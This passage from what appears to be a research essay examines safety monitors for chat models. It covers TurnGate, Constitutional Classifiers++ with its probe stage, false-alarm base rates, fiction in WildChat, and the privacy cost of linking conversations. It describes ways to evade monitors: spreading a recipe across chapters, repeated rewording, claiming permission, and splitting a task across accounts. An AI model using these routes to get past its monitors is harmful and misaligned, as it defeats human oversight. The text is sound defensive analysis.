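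None of the training data was about stories, and TurnGate didn't transfer very well even between its two technical subjects. It missed 41% to 50% of the harmful dialogues when it was trained on one subject and tested on the other, compared with 12% to 21% when it was trained and tested on the same subject. Model-invented scenarios would also need different labels, because the existing labels mark a turn based on a goal that the attacker had from the start. Someone would have to apply the story-removal test after every chapter and mark the first chapter that leaves the reader with something dangerous.

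That work might be easier than it sounds, because the training doesn't seem to need signals from far ahead in the conversation. TurnGate originally learned each decision from the reward at that turn plus the rewards at all later turns. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues, who had also found that attacks often need only about half of their messages, limited this to the next $K$ turns:

$$A_i^{(K)} = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)} r_j.$$

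Here $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$, $T$ is the last turn and $A_i^{(K)}$ is the signal that trains the decision at turn $i$. With $K = 0$, each decision is trained only on its own reward. Each version received a combined score from 0 to 1, which balances harmless dialogues let through against harmful ones blocked on time and gives partial credit for early blocks. The version with $K = 0$ scored 0.661 and the one that used all later rewards scored 0.664.

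Longer windows looked better when every version used the same alarm threshold of 0.5, but most of that advantage disappeared once Wei and colleagues chose a threshold for each version on separate data. The finding applies only to training, since TurnGate still read the whole dialogue before each decision. A monitor without access to the earlier chapters could miss the recipe spread across them. Wei and colleagues' repeat of the original method scored 0.644 at the original threshold, while Shen and colleagues had reported 0.699, so differences of a few thousandths mean very little.

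### Judging a reply in its conversation

Anthropic has built monitors for the narrower purpose of stopping Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Its developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An output classifier of this kind evaluates a reply without the conversation needed to interpret it.

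In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in its conversation while Claude is still writing it. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first stage that needs less compute. In the final system, this stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations and turns it into a risk score. Claude has already computed those activations to write the reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combines both scores. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, which keeps a single alarming word from setting it off.

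| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. During a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% it reported for the original system in 2025. The table gives a fairer comparison, where the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries and the single exchange classifier refused slightly fewer than the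 final system.

The evidence on robustness is good but rests on few discovered weaknesses. Testers made roughly 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. The same number of attempts would have turned up about four weaknesses at the earlier design's rate, so chance could explain part of the improvement.

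A low refusal rate is also easier to achieve when the monitor covers only a few subjects. Odile's forged note and the flour-store lock fall outside those subjects, so these classifiers should not flag them, and the published tests don't report results for fiction separately. Reading each reply in context should suit long stories, but a monitor covering every kind of harm would have to distinguish far more dark scenes from dangerous ones.

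### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with impressive accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because malicious conversations are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of a million conversations are malicious, and that a monitor detects 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It then raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

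$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.7\%.$$

At five minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 900 hours to review them all. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the last 5% of attacks. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce about 500 false alarms, and roughly two in three alarms would be correct.

However, Anthropic's 0.05% can't safely be used in this calculation, because it measures queries rather than conversations and includes any justified refusals. If each conversation had ten queries and the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 0.5% of conversations, or around 5,000 in the example. People who write long stories would encounter false alarms more often than people who ask one question.

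### How people write fiction with chat models

Ordinary fiction often resembles what monitors are meant to detect, so false alarms would also fall unevenly among users. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. About 34% involved fiction. A few very active users wrote most of it, and the share falls to 7.1% if each user is counted once.

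Automatic tools labeled 35% of the fiction conversations "toxic", compared with about 7% of the others (calculated from the published counts). A conversation gets this label if either of two tools flags any single turn. The label doesn't mean that the story could hurt anyone, and many of the labels may reflect sexual content, which appeared in 27% of the fiction. Still, a monitor that reacted to a single flagged turn would interrupt more than a third of the fiction conversations. Corll's false-alarm rate is weak evidence about these conversations, because the harmless WildChat conversations in that test had no flagged turns.

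Many users wrote the same story repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues distinguish "story cyclers", who rework one idea for a while and then move to another, from "infinite story demanders", who may request nearly the same story for months. One story cycler sent dozens of versions of a story about two time travellers over a couple of weeks, changing a scarf into a magical scarf or adding a motive. Sometimes the user stayed in the conversation and asked for another chapter. Among the most active 2% of fiction users, 69% of opening prompts repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one.

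This can look to a monitor like an attacker who keeps rewording a request. Corll's formula treats several similar messages in a row as strong enough evidence of an attack to reach the alarm threshold by itself. The time-travel writer had more than 900 conversations in eleven months. With a 1% false-alarm rate per conversation, they could expect about nine false alarms even if their stories were no more suspicious than anyone else's messages.

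WildChat isn't a representative sample. The service was free and needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the model's limits, and its users probably knew more about technology than most. Gupta and colleagues also didn't measure how often the model was the first to introduce something malicious, so their study doesn't show how common model-invented scenarios are, though it is evidence about the innocent behaviour that a monitor has to tolerate.

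### Responses short of blocking

The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If every alarm ends the conversation, the monitor in the example interrupts more than ten honest users for each malicious one. Anthropic's first stage can flag 5.5% of traffic because its alarms only lead to further checking. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues similarly suggest that a monitor update its risk estimate after each turn and send the conversation for review when the evidence passes a threshold.

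For model-invented scenarios, removing the dangerous detail is probably the best response. The user asked how Bram's evening went and didn't ask how to open a lock, so the service could have the model rewrite the scene with the method left vague. An honest user might not notice. The conversation history would then contain the rewritten scene, so later chapters wouldn't build on the instructions. However, the occasional heist novelist would lose detail they needed, and users whose harmless scenes the monitor misjudged would get slightly worse ones.

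Asking about the user's purpose reveals little, because anyone can say that they are writing a novel. If 95% of the honest users and 90% of the malicious ones in the example gave that answer, 8.3% of those giving it would be malicious, barely below the original 8.7%. Talos found that many real attackers got what they wanted simply by claiming to have permission. It may be more useful to ask about the story, for example whether the reader needs to understand the lock or only to believe that Bram can open it. The answer helps the model write a better scene without requiring users to prove that they are innocent.

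Some systems try to choose between such responses automatically. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) present a defence called *TRACE*, which is unrelated to the training method of the same name. It detects cues in the conversation, compares two hypotheses about the user, and selects an action and a reply to fit the more likely intent. This could suit ordinary attacks, but when the model invents the scenario, the reply may be dangerous even if the user's intent is innocent. TurnGate can only pass or block, and in its tests a block ends the conversation. Shen and colleagues suggest future work on supportive replies that steer the user away from harm.

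### The privacy cost of linking conversations

A monitor that links several conversations can detect a task divided among them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that linking activity across accounts caught cyber misuse earlier, and with fewer refusals of harmless conversations, than judging each conversation alone. The advantage shrank as unrelated traffic grew, and the method didn't solve the problem.

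To link conversations, a service has to know which ones come from the same person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes a stable identifier such as an account, and suggests that companies may want stronger identity or payment checks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that such checks reduce access and privacy. People without the right documents may lose the service altogether, and everyone else leaves a longer record under their own name.

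That record can be very personal when users write fiction. WildChat's users agreed twice to let researchers publish their conversations, and automatic tools removed names and addresses. Later studies still found sensitive information in the data. Gupta and colleagues grouped 12,947 disguised internet addresses into an estimated 10,082 users, partly by matching similar prompts from the same region. People who return to the same characters for months may be recognisable from their stories, even without an account.

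Linking conversations is harder to justify for model-invented scenarios than for divided tasks, because the invention and everything built on it usually appear in one conversation. The exception is when a user copies text from one chat into another. WildChat's most active fiction writer often did this, restarting a story until a reply seemed worth keeping and then pasting part of it into the next prompt. A monitor that read only the new conversation would attribute the pasted text to the user, whereas the linked record would show that the model wrote it.
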